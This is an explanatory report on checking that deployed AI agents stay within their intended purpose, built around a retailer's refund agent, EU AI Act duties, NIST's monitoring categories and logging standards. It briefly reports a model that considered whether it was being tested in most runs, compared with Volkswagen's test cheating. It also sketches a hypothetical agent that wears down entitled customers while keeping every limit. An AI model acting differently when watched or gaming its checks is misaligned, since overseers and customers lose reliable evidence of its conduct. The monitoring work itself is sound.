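# Quality Assurance of Autonomous Systems After Deployment: Checking That They Stay Within Their Intended Purpose

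## What post-deployment quality assurance checks, and who does it

Post-deployment quality assurance means checking that a system already in use still does its job and nothing else. The practice is older than modern AI. By 2008 software teams were settling on DevOps, which ties software development to daily operation and builds automated tests into both. MLOps later did the same for machine-learning models. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) trace that history for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, and note that these tools supply only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

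Autonomy makes checking harder. An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one, so people often learn of a mistake only from the records, if at all. Driverless taxis are autonomous systems, and so are AI agents, which plan a series of steps with a language model and carry them out with software tools, such as a company database or a payment service. Hospital AI is a borderline case because it often only advises a clinician, but hospitals face much the same problem of checking it in use.

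Suppose a retailer buys an agent from a software company to answer customers' questions about their orders and to pay refunds of up to €100 for goods that arrived damaged. Someone at the retailer has to be able to tell, month after month, whether the agent is still doing this job.

### Who does the checking

The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses a system in its own work. The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has another firm develop it, and supplies it under its own name. One organisation can be both, such as a bank that builds an agent for its own back office, though the bank will probably still rent the agent's language model from another company.

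In either organisation, the quality assurance function is the people who check that a system meets its requirements and who are somewhat independent of those who build or run it. Independence matters because a manager who has promised savings from the refund agent has an incentive to interpret ambiguous records favourably. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common.

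The parties also differ in what they can see. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by their access. Internal teams can examine the model and its training data. Trusted outside auditors can read the documentation and run tests under controlled access, and regulators can do at least as much. Independent researchers and ordinary users can only try inputs and observe the outputs. This ranking fits a provider's internal team better than a deployer's. The retailer's own staff, checking an agent they bought, may know as little about the model's insides as an outside researcher does, but they know how the agent is actually used, which the provider often doesn't. Rao and colleagues, citing the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, note that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use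 and passes the information on. A full check therefore usually needs both the provider and the deployer.

The terms provider and deployer come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends and describes in its documents and sales material. The Act places its fullest monitoring duty on providers of high-risk systems, which include systems used in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, these providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and use it to evaluate whether the system still complies. An amending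 law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Those sections contain the requirements that the monitoring has to check, so providers have little to check against before then. The duty would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not the refund agent.

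### Verification and validation

Checking whether an agent still does its job involves both verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the system meets its stated limits, for example whether every refund stayed under €100 and went to the customer who placed the order. Validation means checking whether the system achieves its purpose, in this case whether customers with damaged goods get their money and others do not.

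An agent can pass either check and fail the other. If it refuses every claim, it never breaks the €100 limit but is useless. If it settles claims quickly and correctly by searching customers' private messages, it achieves its goal by means the retailer never allowed.

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies on monitoring machine-learning systems, defines the two terms a little differently. Continuous verification means checking whether the conditions of use still match the developers' assumptions, and continuous validation means checking whether the model has the effect people wanted. The two usages become similar once an organisation writes the conditions of use into its limits. The review's definitions do highlight a practical difference between looking for causes of failure (verification) and looking at results (validation).

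Checking whether an agent's results are right takes longer and costs more than checking whether it stays within its limits. A line of code can compare a payment with a €100 limit, but someone has to find out whether the parcel really arrived damaged to know whether the payment was right. A trusted judgement on a single recorded case is called a label, and the literature that Rao and colleagues review describes labels from live use as often late, costly or missing. An organisation under pressure will tend to verify a lot and validate little, so it can end up able to show that its agent keeps to its limits without knowing whether the agent does its job well.

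### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Providers test their systems before release, and careful deployers test them again before switching them on. These tests find faults and provide a baseline for measuring later changes, but they cannot replace checks while the systems are in use.

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a test shows only a sample of what an agent does. If the refund agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an error on each task, independent of the other tasks, a test of 500 tasks has about a 61% chance of finding no errors (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). At 10,000 tasks a month, the agent would make about ten errors a month.

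Conditions and users also change. Vadlamani and colleagues point to data that shifts over time, people who adapt their behaviour to a system's outputs, and unplanned uses. Their example of unplanned use is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users steered into posting abuse in 2016. In the retailer's case, customers might learn from one another which wording gets a refund. A change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or results is usually called drift, and tests run before release cannot include drift that happens later.

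Vendors can also change a system after it is deployed. Participants in NIST's workshops said it was difficult to keep up with rapid releases and to make sure, before a new feature goes live, that they can monitor it and that it fits their policies. If the provider replaces the language model inside the refund agent, the retailer's existing test results are for a system it no longer runs.

Some models also consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from Anthropic, did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The figure does not show that this made the model behave any better, but it weakens the inference from good behaviour in a test to good behaviour in use. Regulators have met a cruder form of the problem in cars. Volkswagen programmed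 its diesel engines to recognise a laboratory test and run cleaner during it, a scandal that Vadlamani and colleagues cite as a case of test manipulation.

### Monitoring and assurance

Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" to mean any measurement of a system in operation, whether continuous or not. Assurance is justified confidence that the system stays within its intended purpose, and reaching it requires judgement as well as monitoring data.

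Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, argues that much AI governance consists of dashboards and periodic reviews, with no settled procedure for deciding when to restrict a system, reassess it or hold it back. Alsayed is affiliated with an AI assurance firm and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the gap is easy to illustrate. Suppose the retailer's dashboard shows that 2% of refunds went to customers whose goods arrived intact. The retailer still needs a threshold to decide whether that is acceptable. It might compare the figure with the error rate of its human staff, if it has measured that.

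Without an agreed criterion, the same observations can support opposite conclusions. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants more often and argued that it discriminated. The developer replied that the scores were fair in another sense, calibration, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. More monitoring would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which criterion the tool had to meet.

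Assurance also depends on how well the monitoring can detect departures, meaning cases in which the system acts outside its intended purpose or someone uses it outside that purpose. A month without alarms is reassuring only if a departure would have set one off. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability can change as the technology develops. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the features of new models that make monitoring possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

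How monitoring relates to auditing, a separate examination against set criteria, is still unsettled. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work by Rao and colleagues, lists this among the open questions.

### NIST's six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues published the most systematic survey of the field so far in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They first drafted a set of categories from 23 papers that either described monitoring in real use or advanced the methods for it. Between April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with about 200 outside experts from universities and industry and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team expanded the set of papers to 87 by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks into categories of monitoring and of the difficulties involved,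 and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

The method is suited to mapping what practitioners and researchers talk about, which may not match what goes wrong most often. The team took participants' remarks from notes and kept them anonymous, so an outsider cannot tell how many organisations made a given complaint. Rao and colleagues also concede that their six categories overlap. The table lists them, using the refund agent as an example.

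| Kind of monitoring | What it measures | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether functions and features still work as intended | Do customers with damaged goods get the right refund? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure keeps up a consistent service | Does the agent respond at busy hours? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including transparency and quality of output | What do customers ask the agent for, and do they understand its answers? |
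| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Can a customer trick the agent into a larger payment? |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards, controls and guidelines | Did every payment respect the €100 limit and consumer law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects downstream | Do agents like this one, across many shops, refuse some groups more often? |

Checking that a system stays within its intended purpose falls mainly under functionality and compliance. Functionality covers whether the agent does its job. Checking that it does nothing else fits better under compliance, because the limits on an agent's actions are controls that it must respect. An organisation that measured only functionality could fail to notice that an agent that handles refunds perfectly has also begun to offer customers legal advice.

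Rao and colleagues found that when checking functionality, practitioners were less concerned with choosing what to measure than with finding good ways to measure it. When checking compliance, they struggled mostly with deciding what to look for. Anyone checking whether a system stays within its intended purpose faces both problems.

Post-deployment checks cover human factors because a system's intended purpose includes who uses it. A workshop participant remarked that what is at stake depends on whether the users are children, doctors or office staff. An agent whose behavior hasn't changed can still fall outside its purpose if a different group of people starts using it. Rao and colleagues suspect that human factors are relatively underexplored, because they took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature and produced a wider range of difficulties than any other category.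 A security failure can also take a system outside its purpose, but security monitoring looks for the attack or the weakness that allowed it.

### The order of the work

Each step of the checking depends on the one before. The retailer first turns the agent's purpose into limits that a person or a program can check: which customers, which claims, how much money, and which tools. It then records each task as a trace, an ordered record of the inputs, model outputs, tool calls, actions and approvals. The quality assurance staff compare the traces with the limits to find departures, using fixed rules where these are sufficient and sampling or statistical tests otherwise.

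When a check finds a problem, somebody has to respond. If the agent has paid €400 to a persuasive customer, the retailer may suspend its access to the payment service that afternoon and spend longer on corrective action, which means removing the cause and checking that the removal worked. Changes to the agent call for reassessment, whether they come from such a repair, a vendor's new model or the retailer's wish to expand the agent's use. Managers, customers or a regulator can then examine the results as evidence. How many of these steps an organisation completes depends partly on money and qualified staff, both of which NIST's participants named as barriers.

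## Turning an intended purpose into limits that can be checked

Before a quality assurance team can write limits, it has to establish what the provider and the deployer meant by the system's purpose, because it cannot compare a trace with a phrase such as "handles refunds". In the European Union, the starting point is the legal definition of "intended purpose".

### The legal definition of intended purpose

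Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider" and "the specific context and conditions of use". According to the European Commission's page on Article 3, advertising counts as evidence of the intended purpose, as do the instructions for use and the technical documentation. A sales page can therefore broaden the purpose beyond what the engineers described.

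The provider's intention defines an agent's purpose. A retailer can restrict an agent further than its vendor does, and usually should, but a retailer that goes beyond the vendor's description is using the agent outside its purpose. CEE Legal Matters, a legal news outlet, gives the example of Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Suppose Microsoft's usage policy forbade using Copilot to filter job applications, and someone at a client company used it to screen CVs anyway. The company would have changed Copilot's purpose and could take on the legal duties of a high-risk provider without realising it. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, called the provisions that impose these duties a potential "massive time bomb".

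Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use of an AI system in a way that is "not in accordance with ..." but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For the refund agent, that might be a customer sending a photo of somebody else's broken vase, an employee asking the agent whether a customer looks able to pay by instalments, or a customer's own AI assistant rewording a claim until one version succeeds. A team can list these departures from the intended purpose before the agent starts work.

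The Digital Omnibus did not change either definition. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, rewords only one definition in Article 3, that of a safety component, and adds two about company size.

### When a broad description widens the purpose

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose would include high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable across contexts and functions and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. The system would then count as high-risk, particularly where its capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all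 the materials.

Two vendors could therefore sell the same software and have different legal duties. Suppose one advertises its agent for refund claims on retail orders, demonstrates only refund cases, and states in every document that the agent must not assess customers' finances. The other advertises its agent for every customer conversation, demonstrates it approving loans, and excludes credit decisions only in a clause deep in its terms of service. The Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the second vendor would probably be selling a high-risk system.

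Paragraph 12 is in some tension with Article 3(13). The article defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, but the paragraph relies partly on foreseeability to bring uses within it. On its blog WSGR Data Advisor, the law firm Wilson Sonsini interprets the draft to mean that foreseeable misuse does not in itself become part of the intended purpose. On that reading, foreseeability counts much more against a provider that never set limits on use than against one that set them clearly. This seems right, though providers and regulators could still argue about how consistent the materials have to be.

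The guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the public consultation, and the Commission's website still offers only the May text. Even a final version would not be binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

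Paragraph 12 is useful to a quality assurance team even when its system is far from any high-risk use. If the documents permit everything, reviewers cannot identify any recorded case as a departure. The European Commission asks providers to describe a system's functions in a way that leaves no ambiguity about its scope, and reviewers need the same kind of description.

According to the European Commission, a company cannot avoid the high-risk classification for credit scoring just by having an employee approve each score, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Dividing the work among several agents does not avoid it either. If the refund agent rated customers' payment behaviour and another agent used the ratings to decide who could borrow, the Commission would assess the two as a single system. A team that writes limits for one agent therefore has to check where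 that agent's outputs go.

### What automated driving and ISO/IEC 42001 offer

Carmakers have had more practice at writing conditions down. The engineering body SAE International, in its standard J3016, defines the operational design domain as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, including weather, geography, time of day, and road and traffic features. When Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, the system could drive only on suitable stretches of motorway, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h.

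A car can sense most such conditions or look them up on a map, so it can often detect when it is about to leave its domain. At that point, a system at level 3 of the SAE scale prompts the driver to take over, while a level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe state without a driver's help.

The comparison with software agents holds for operating conditions but not much else. An operational design domain describes the car's surroundings. It does not define the car's job, and many of the rules on what the car may do come from traffic law. A refund agent has no equivalent set of rules, so the retailer has to write one. Some of the agent's surroundings are also harder to sense. The agent can read an order date from a database, but it has to interpret a customer's message to judge whether it amounts to a legal threat. The retailer can copy the planned exit directly, by deciding for every condition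 what the agent does when that condition no longer holds.

A control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires the organisation to ensure that people use an AI system according to its intended uses and accompanying documentation. The standard's guidance adds that the organisation should keep logs that can demonstrate this. The control covers the whole purpose, including parts that an operational design domain leaves out, but it does not prescribe the limits. An auditor could confirm that a retailer has a sound process for keeping its agent within its purpose even if nobody has decided whether a €200 limit applies to each refund or to each order.

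The EU's own standards for high-risk systems may be more specific. Only one, on quality management for providers, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month. For now, a deployer has to work out most of its limits itself.

### From one purpose to five lists

The rest of this report uses a fuller brief for the refund agent described earlier. The agent handles 40,000 cases a month. It may refund up to €200 on orders under 60 days old when goods arrive damaged. It must hand over to staff any case that involves suspected fraud or a legal threat, and it must not advise on credit.

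The retailer's team first collects every document that describes the purpose: the vendor's instructions and sales pages, the contract, and the retailer's own project brief. Where these conflict, the team uses the narrower version until the vendor answers in writing. It then sorts the content into five lists covering tasks, users and affected people, conditions, permitted actions, and required outcomes. The brief above provides entries for three of these lists but doesn't say who may claim or what a good result would be. The team spends most of its effort filling such gaps.

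**Tasks.** The agent decides claims for damaged goods and explains its decisions. The list also states what the agent must not handle, in this case credit. The retailer's ban is wider than the high-risk category in the AI Act. Under the European Commission's draft, a support tool that explains the terms in a credit application, or helps someone complete it, is not high-risk if it takes no part in assessing the applicant. The wider ban is easier to check because a reviewer only has to notice whether the agent advised on credit, not decide whether the advice amounted to an assessment. The team still has to settle small cases, such as whether the agent may direct a customer to the page on payment plans.

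**Users and affected people.** Users may include the customer who placed the order, a gift recipient who finds the item broken, or a daughter writing on behalf of her father. The retailer also has to decide whether to accept claims from customers' AI assistants. The agent also affects some people who never use it, such as the employees who take over its cases. The team should record which customers the agent might serve badly, such as those who write in a second language or blind customers who cannot easily photograph the damage.

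**Conditions.** "Under 60 days old" needs a defined start and end date. Suppose a customer claims on day 58, the agent asks for a photo, and the payment is ready on day 61. The team decides to count from the order date to the claim date, so that the agent's delays do not make the customer lose a refund. "Suspected fraud" needs observable signs, such as a photo that has already appeared in another claim, or a third damage claim from one account within 90 days. The team might define "legal threat" as any message in which the customer mentions a lawyer, a court, a regulator or legal action against the retailer.

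Each condition also needs a rule for what the agent does when the condition is not met. The agent's authority ends after 60 days, but EU law generally makes sellers liable for faulty goods for at least two years, so a claim on day 61 should go to a member of staff. If the agent instead told the customer that it was too late to claim, it would stay within the payment limit but mislead the customer about the law.

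**Permitted actions.** Here the team lists which tools the agent may use, on which records, and up to what amount. If the €200 limit applied to each refund, a customer with a €600 order could collect three refunds of €200. The team therefore applies it to the order as a whole. For a refund of amount *a* on an order that has already had refunds totalling *R*, the payment is within limits only if

*a* + *R* ≤ €200 and (claim date − order date) < 60 days.

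The money must go back to the original payment method. The agent may read the order and the messages about it, write to the customer, and hand the case to staff. Anything not on the list is forbidden. A list of forbidden actions would have required the team to think of everything an agent might try.

**Required outcomes.** The team sets numerical targets for the job the agent is meant to do. It might require that at least 97% of entitled customers receive the correct refund within five days, and that no more than 1% of refunds go to people who were not entitled. Both targets are necessary because an agent can improve the first number by paying everyone, or the second by paying almost no one, while making the other worse.

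### Sorting the limits by how to check them

The lists mix three kinds of items. A program can test some of them on every action by comparing fields in the record with a fixed rule. Others require a person or an AI judge (a model that grades another system's recorded behaviour) to read the trace and judge what happened. The rest depend on facts that are not in the trace and emerge only later, if at all. The table sorts the main limits on the refund agent into these three kinds.

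| List | Limit on the refund agent | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Gives no advice on credit | Judgement of the trace |
| Tasks | Explains its decisions accurately | Judgement of the trace |
| Users and affected people | Claimant's account matches the order | Rule on each action |
| Users and affected people | Customers with equally good claims fare equally well | Later results, compared across groups |
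| Conditions | Order under 60 days old on the date of the claim | Rule on each action |
| Conditions | Legal threats go to staff | Judgement of the trace |
| Conditions | Suspected fraud goes to staff | Rule for listed signs; judgement for the rest |
| Permitted actions | No more than €200 in total per order | Rule on each action |
| Permitted actions | Reads only this order and the messages about it | Rule on each action |
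| Permitted actions | Promises nothing that it cannot deliver | Judgement of the trace |
| Required outcomes | Entitled customers get the right amount | Later results |
| Required outcomes | Other people do not get paid | Later results |

The sorting largely determines how much work the checking takes. A rule can check 40,000 traces a month with almost no effort. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each trace, reading them all would take about 3,300 hours a month, or about 22 people working 150 hours each. The team therefore has a strong reason to turn judgements into rules where it can, and to reserve human reading for a sample or for the most doubtful cases.

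A rule that can be checked often misses part of the limit it stands in for. The team could search the agent's messages for "loan", "interest" and "instalment" and send the matches to a reviewer, but this would miss a message such as "you could always spread the cost", which is also advice on credit. The search is a sensible way to choose cases for review, but a month without matches does not show that the agent gave no such advice. Keeping the original limit in the list next to the rule helps prevent people from treating the two as the same.

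Results that arrive later reveal some kinds of mistake more reliably than others. If the agent pays a false claim, the retailer might discover the fraud when it collects the goods, but an honest customer whose claim is refused may shop elsewhere instead of complaining. The retailer has to look for those customers, for instance by having staff reconsider some of the refused claims. Otherwise its figures will make the agent look too generous and rarely too strict.

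Some limits become easier to check if the retailer changes the process around the agent. For example, reviewers might have had to judge from a conversation whether the claimant was the person who placed the order. If the retailer requires people to log in before they claim, a rule can compare the claimant's account with the one that placed the order. This rule shuts out the gift recipient, whom the purpose may include, so the gift recipient needs another way to claim.

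### Can a fixed purpose bound an agent?

*EU AI Act and GPAI* (LexisNexis, 2025) traces the idea of an intended purpose to EU product safety law and finds that it fits awkwardly with general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and Copilot, which has no single aim. Agents add to the difficulty because they plan their own steps and may plan them differently later, whereas a circular saw cuts in much the same way throughout its life. One could conclude that no description written in advance can set limits for an agent, since a narrow description would make every new and useful step a departure from the intended purpose, and a broad one would allow any step.

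The refund agent could take steps that nobody listed. When a customer is angry about a €320 lamp and the agent can refund only €200, it might add a €120 voucher, order a replacement through the warehouse system, or charge the rest of the refund to another of the customer's orders. A team could never list every acceptable and unacceptable sequence of steps.

The retailer can restrict what the agent is authorized to do and how large the effects can be without predicting the steps. If the agent has no access to the voucher or warehouse system, it cannot use either, whatever its plan. A payment service that checks each refund against the item in the claim would block the transfer to another order. Computer security has long relied on the same principle, called least privilege, which gives each program only the access its job requires.

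Limits can also apply to the agent's effects, such as the total it pays out. With 40,000 cases a month and at most €200 per order, the agent could in theory pay out €8 million a month. If refunds for damaged goods normally come to about €1.2 million, the retailer could have the payment service stop at €1.5 million and alert someone. That ceiling holds however the agent issues refunds, provided that it is enforced outside the agent. Instructing the agent never to exceed €200 does not enforce that limit, because the language model may misread the instruction or a customer may persuade it to make an exception.

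Access rules show that fixed limits can bound an agent, but they leave three weak spots. The most obvious is what the agent writes. An agent that may write to customers can promise them things, and access rules don't limit how much those promises cost. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline was liable whether or not the chatbot could access its payment system.

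Limits on authority also do not prevent an agent from taking permitted actions for bad reasons. The refund agent needs the delivery address to find the order, and the retailer cannot easily stop it from treating a postcode as a sign of dishonesty. Each refusal would be within the agent's authority, and the pattern would show up only if someone compared results across neighbourhoods. The table therefore lists equal treatment under later results.

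The reply is weakest for agents with very general jobs. An office assistant with access to email, a web browser and the company's files has such broad authority that a limit on it rules out little. The deployer can narrow the access for each task, so that an assistant booking a train cannot open the payroll, but somebody has to set up these restrictions, and they make the assistant less useful.

In one area, EU lawmakers consider what a system can foreseeably produce as well as its stated purpose. The Digital Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may not market a system intended for that purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. Describing an image generator as a tool for fashion designers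 therefore does not exempt it if users can readily produce the banned images.

On balance, a fixed purpose can constrain an agent fairly well if it limits what the agent may access and change, and if the agent's job is narrow enough for those limits to prevent most of the harm. Limits on individual steps are worth adding when it also matters how the agent does the job, such as when it must pass a legal threat to staff before replying.

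### Keeping every limit and failing the purpose

Suppose 30,000 of the 40,000 claims the refund agent handles each month are valid. The agent asks each customer for a photo of the damage, then often for another in better light, and then for one of the packaging. Some customers no longer have the packaging, and others lose patience. As a result, 6,000 customers with valid claims give up, and the agent records their cases as closed by the customer.

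One entitled customer in five has received nothing, although the agent has broken none of the limits on its actions. At an average refund of €40, that comes to €240,000 a month, which the retailer's accounts may well show as a saving. Each refund is under €200, is for a recent order, and goes to the right account. Staff receive all the legal threats and suspected frauds. Reviewers who read single traces find little to object to, because a request for a clearer photo is reasonable on its own. The accuracy figure also looks excellent if the team calculates it only from decided claims, which leaves out the abandoned ones.

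The team could limit the agent to two photo requests per claim. That would stop this behaviour, but the agent might still wear customers down with slow replies or confusing questions. The list of required outcomes is a better place to catch the problem because it applies however the agent loses customers. The team has to count every claim that a customer opened, including those without a decision. It could also send a few hundred randomly chosen claims to human staff each month and compare how many customers give up in each group. If 4% abandon their claims with staff and 15% with the agent (6,000 of 40,000), the retailer has grounds to investigate, even though no rule has flagged a case.

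Sometimes the mistake is in the limits themselves. If the retailer starts selling made-to-order sofas that take ten weeks to arrive, every order for one will be more than 60 days old before the customer can see whether the sofa is damaged. The agent will correctly pass every damage claim on these sofas to staff, so the count of departures will stay at zero while the queue grows. Someone has to notice that the handovers cluster around one product and ask why the list counts from the order date to find the cause. Counting from delivery would fix the problem, if the vendor's documents allow the agent to handle orders that old.

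## Recording what the system does and where it is used

The retailer needs records that link each handover to a product to notice that handovers cluster around made-to-order sofas. It cannot create these records afterwards. If it did not store the agent's messages in March, it cannot find out in June whether the agent gave credit advice that month. The retailer therefore needs an inventory of the systems in use and a trace of each task before checking starts.

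### The inventory

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that a provider should begin with an exhaustive list of its agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, because an agent's legal duties depend on these facts and hardly at all on its internal design. In their survey of common agent types, a customer service agent connects to a customer database, a ticketing system, a payment gateway, a knowledge base, and email or chat. The agent could exceed its limits at any of these connections, and a quality assurance team can look for evidence at each one.

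A deployer's inventory also has to record who is responsible for the system and where people use it. The entry for the refund agent might name the head of customer service as the owner, the person who can restrict the agent or switch it off, and note that it works in the website chat and by email but not on the phone. The entry would also list the agent's permissions. The team should regularly compare that list with the access the connected systems actually grant, because somebody may have let the agent issue vouchers during a test and never withdrawn that permission.

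Recording the version takes care because the language model, the written instructions, the tools and the reference material can all change separately. The retailer can number each combination, such as configuration 37, and assign a new number whenever any part changes. Some model companies let customers request a model by a general name that points to the newest release, so the record should include the exact release used.

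### The trace of one refund

In this example, a customer reports that a €74 lamp, ordered 12 days earlier, arrived with a cracked base.

| Field | Entry | Use in checking |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:02:11 to 14:05:48 UTC | Put events in order; work out the age of the order |
| Version | Configuration 37 | Compare results before and after a change |
| User role | Customer, logged in to the account that placed the order | Check who made the claim |
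| Input | Message about the cracked base, with one photo | Judge whether the claim was for damage |
| Tool calls | Order lookup; refund request for €74; each tool's reply | See what information the agent had |
| Data touched | Order 58213 and the messages about it | Look for access to anything else |
| Action | €74 to the original card; explanation to the customer, in full | Compare with the permitted actions |
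| Approval | Automatic: €0 + €74 ≤ €200 and 12 days < 60 | See which check allowed the payment |
| Result | Payment confirmed, reference R-90417; warehouse found the base cracked on 10 November | Decide whether the refund was right |

The warehouse's finding arrives a week after the refund, so every department has to use the same case number. The payment confirmation should come from the payment service, not from the agent's summary of its own work. Otherwise a reviewer cannot tell a completed refund from one the agent requested but the service rejected.

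It helps to write part of the record before the agent acts. In the blog post *Output Assurance*, Hemingway (2026) describes a proposed scheme that checks the agent's authority, registers the action as open, records the assumptions and the approval, and closes the entry once the outcome matches what the approver intended. This adds work to every action, but if the agent crashes halfway through a refund, the entry stays open and somebody can check whether the money moved.

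Many software teams store traces of what their software does in OpenTelemetry's open format. Each trace divides a task into timed steps and links each step to the one that started it, so a reviewer can follow a refund from the customer's message to the payment service. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI also standardise the names of fields such as the model and the tool. The 2025 versions did not record the text of messages by default. A retailer that kept this setting could see that its agent wrote to a customer at 14:05, but not whether it gave advice on credit.

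### Legal duties and draft standards

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications (unplanned changes after release that affect compliance or alter the assessed purpose) and support monitoring by both provider and deployer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the Act prescribes particular fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those fields are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out for themselves which fields to record.

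Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, says providers must also explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says deployers commonly lack proof of monitoring and log retention.

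Both duties to keep logs cover only logs "under their control". Nannini and colleagues explain that the company that supplies an agent's language model has separate legal obligations. A log that exists only on that company's servers might therefore fall outside both duties. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but the retailer can still use these rules as a minimum and use a contract to cover logs that only the model company holds.

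The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed "within the boundaries of its intended purpose". The definition mentions authorities and providers as the ones verifying this, but deployers need the same ability. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. In the retailer's case, that would include the agent failing to pass on a legal threat, which would not appear in a log of completed handovers. Where harm would be irreversible, the draft requires providers to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it, which may take far longer than six months.

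ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of international standard 24970, describes how to log a system's events. A log entry can contain a timestamp, source, event type, data and severity level. Normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight can each trigger an entry. The system's documentation has to justify the choice of events to log and specify what happens when, for example, the log's memory is full. If this happens to a refund agent, the safer choice is to stop paying refunds until logging works again.

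According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the ISO draft requires information such as error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. This information helps more with detecting malfunctions than departures from the intended purpose. When the agent refunds the wrong person, nothing malfunctions and no error code appears, so the retailer has to rely on the entries for the customer's request and its outcome.

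In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the ISO standard had become a final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. A Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), still listed both as under development in July. Publication of the European standard won't immediately settle what complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews such standards, and they create a presumption of conformity only once the EU's Official Journal refers to them.

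### Where the records fail

Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as a difficulty in monitoring. The retailer holds the orders, the software company holds the agent's steps, the model company may hold the model's inputs and outputs, and a payment firm holds the payments. Each may use its own case numbers and deletion dates. If the model company deletes its logs after 30 days and the retailer starts investigating six weeks after an incident, the model company's part of the record is gone. The retailer has the most leverage before it signs the contracts, when it can insist on a shared case number, a right to export the logs and a common retention period.

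Some AI use never reaches the retailer's systems. An employee may paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot on a personal account and copy back the answer, which then looks like the employee's own work. *Statement 38*, part of an Australian government standard for public agencies, suggests logging the AI services in use as part of security monitoring. These logs can reveal chatbot use on an office computer but not on a private phone. An anonymous survey may give a rough idea of the use that logging misses.

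Departments can also build agents with ordinary office software without telling anyone. These agents still leave signs, such as access keys, charges from AI model providers and accounts that are active through the night. Comparing the payment service's list of active keys with the inventory is an easy way to find an unregistered agent that can spend money.

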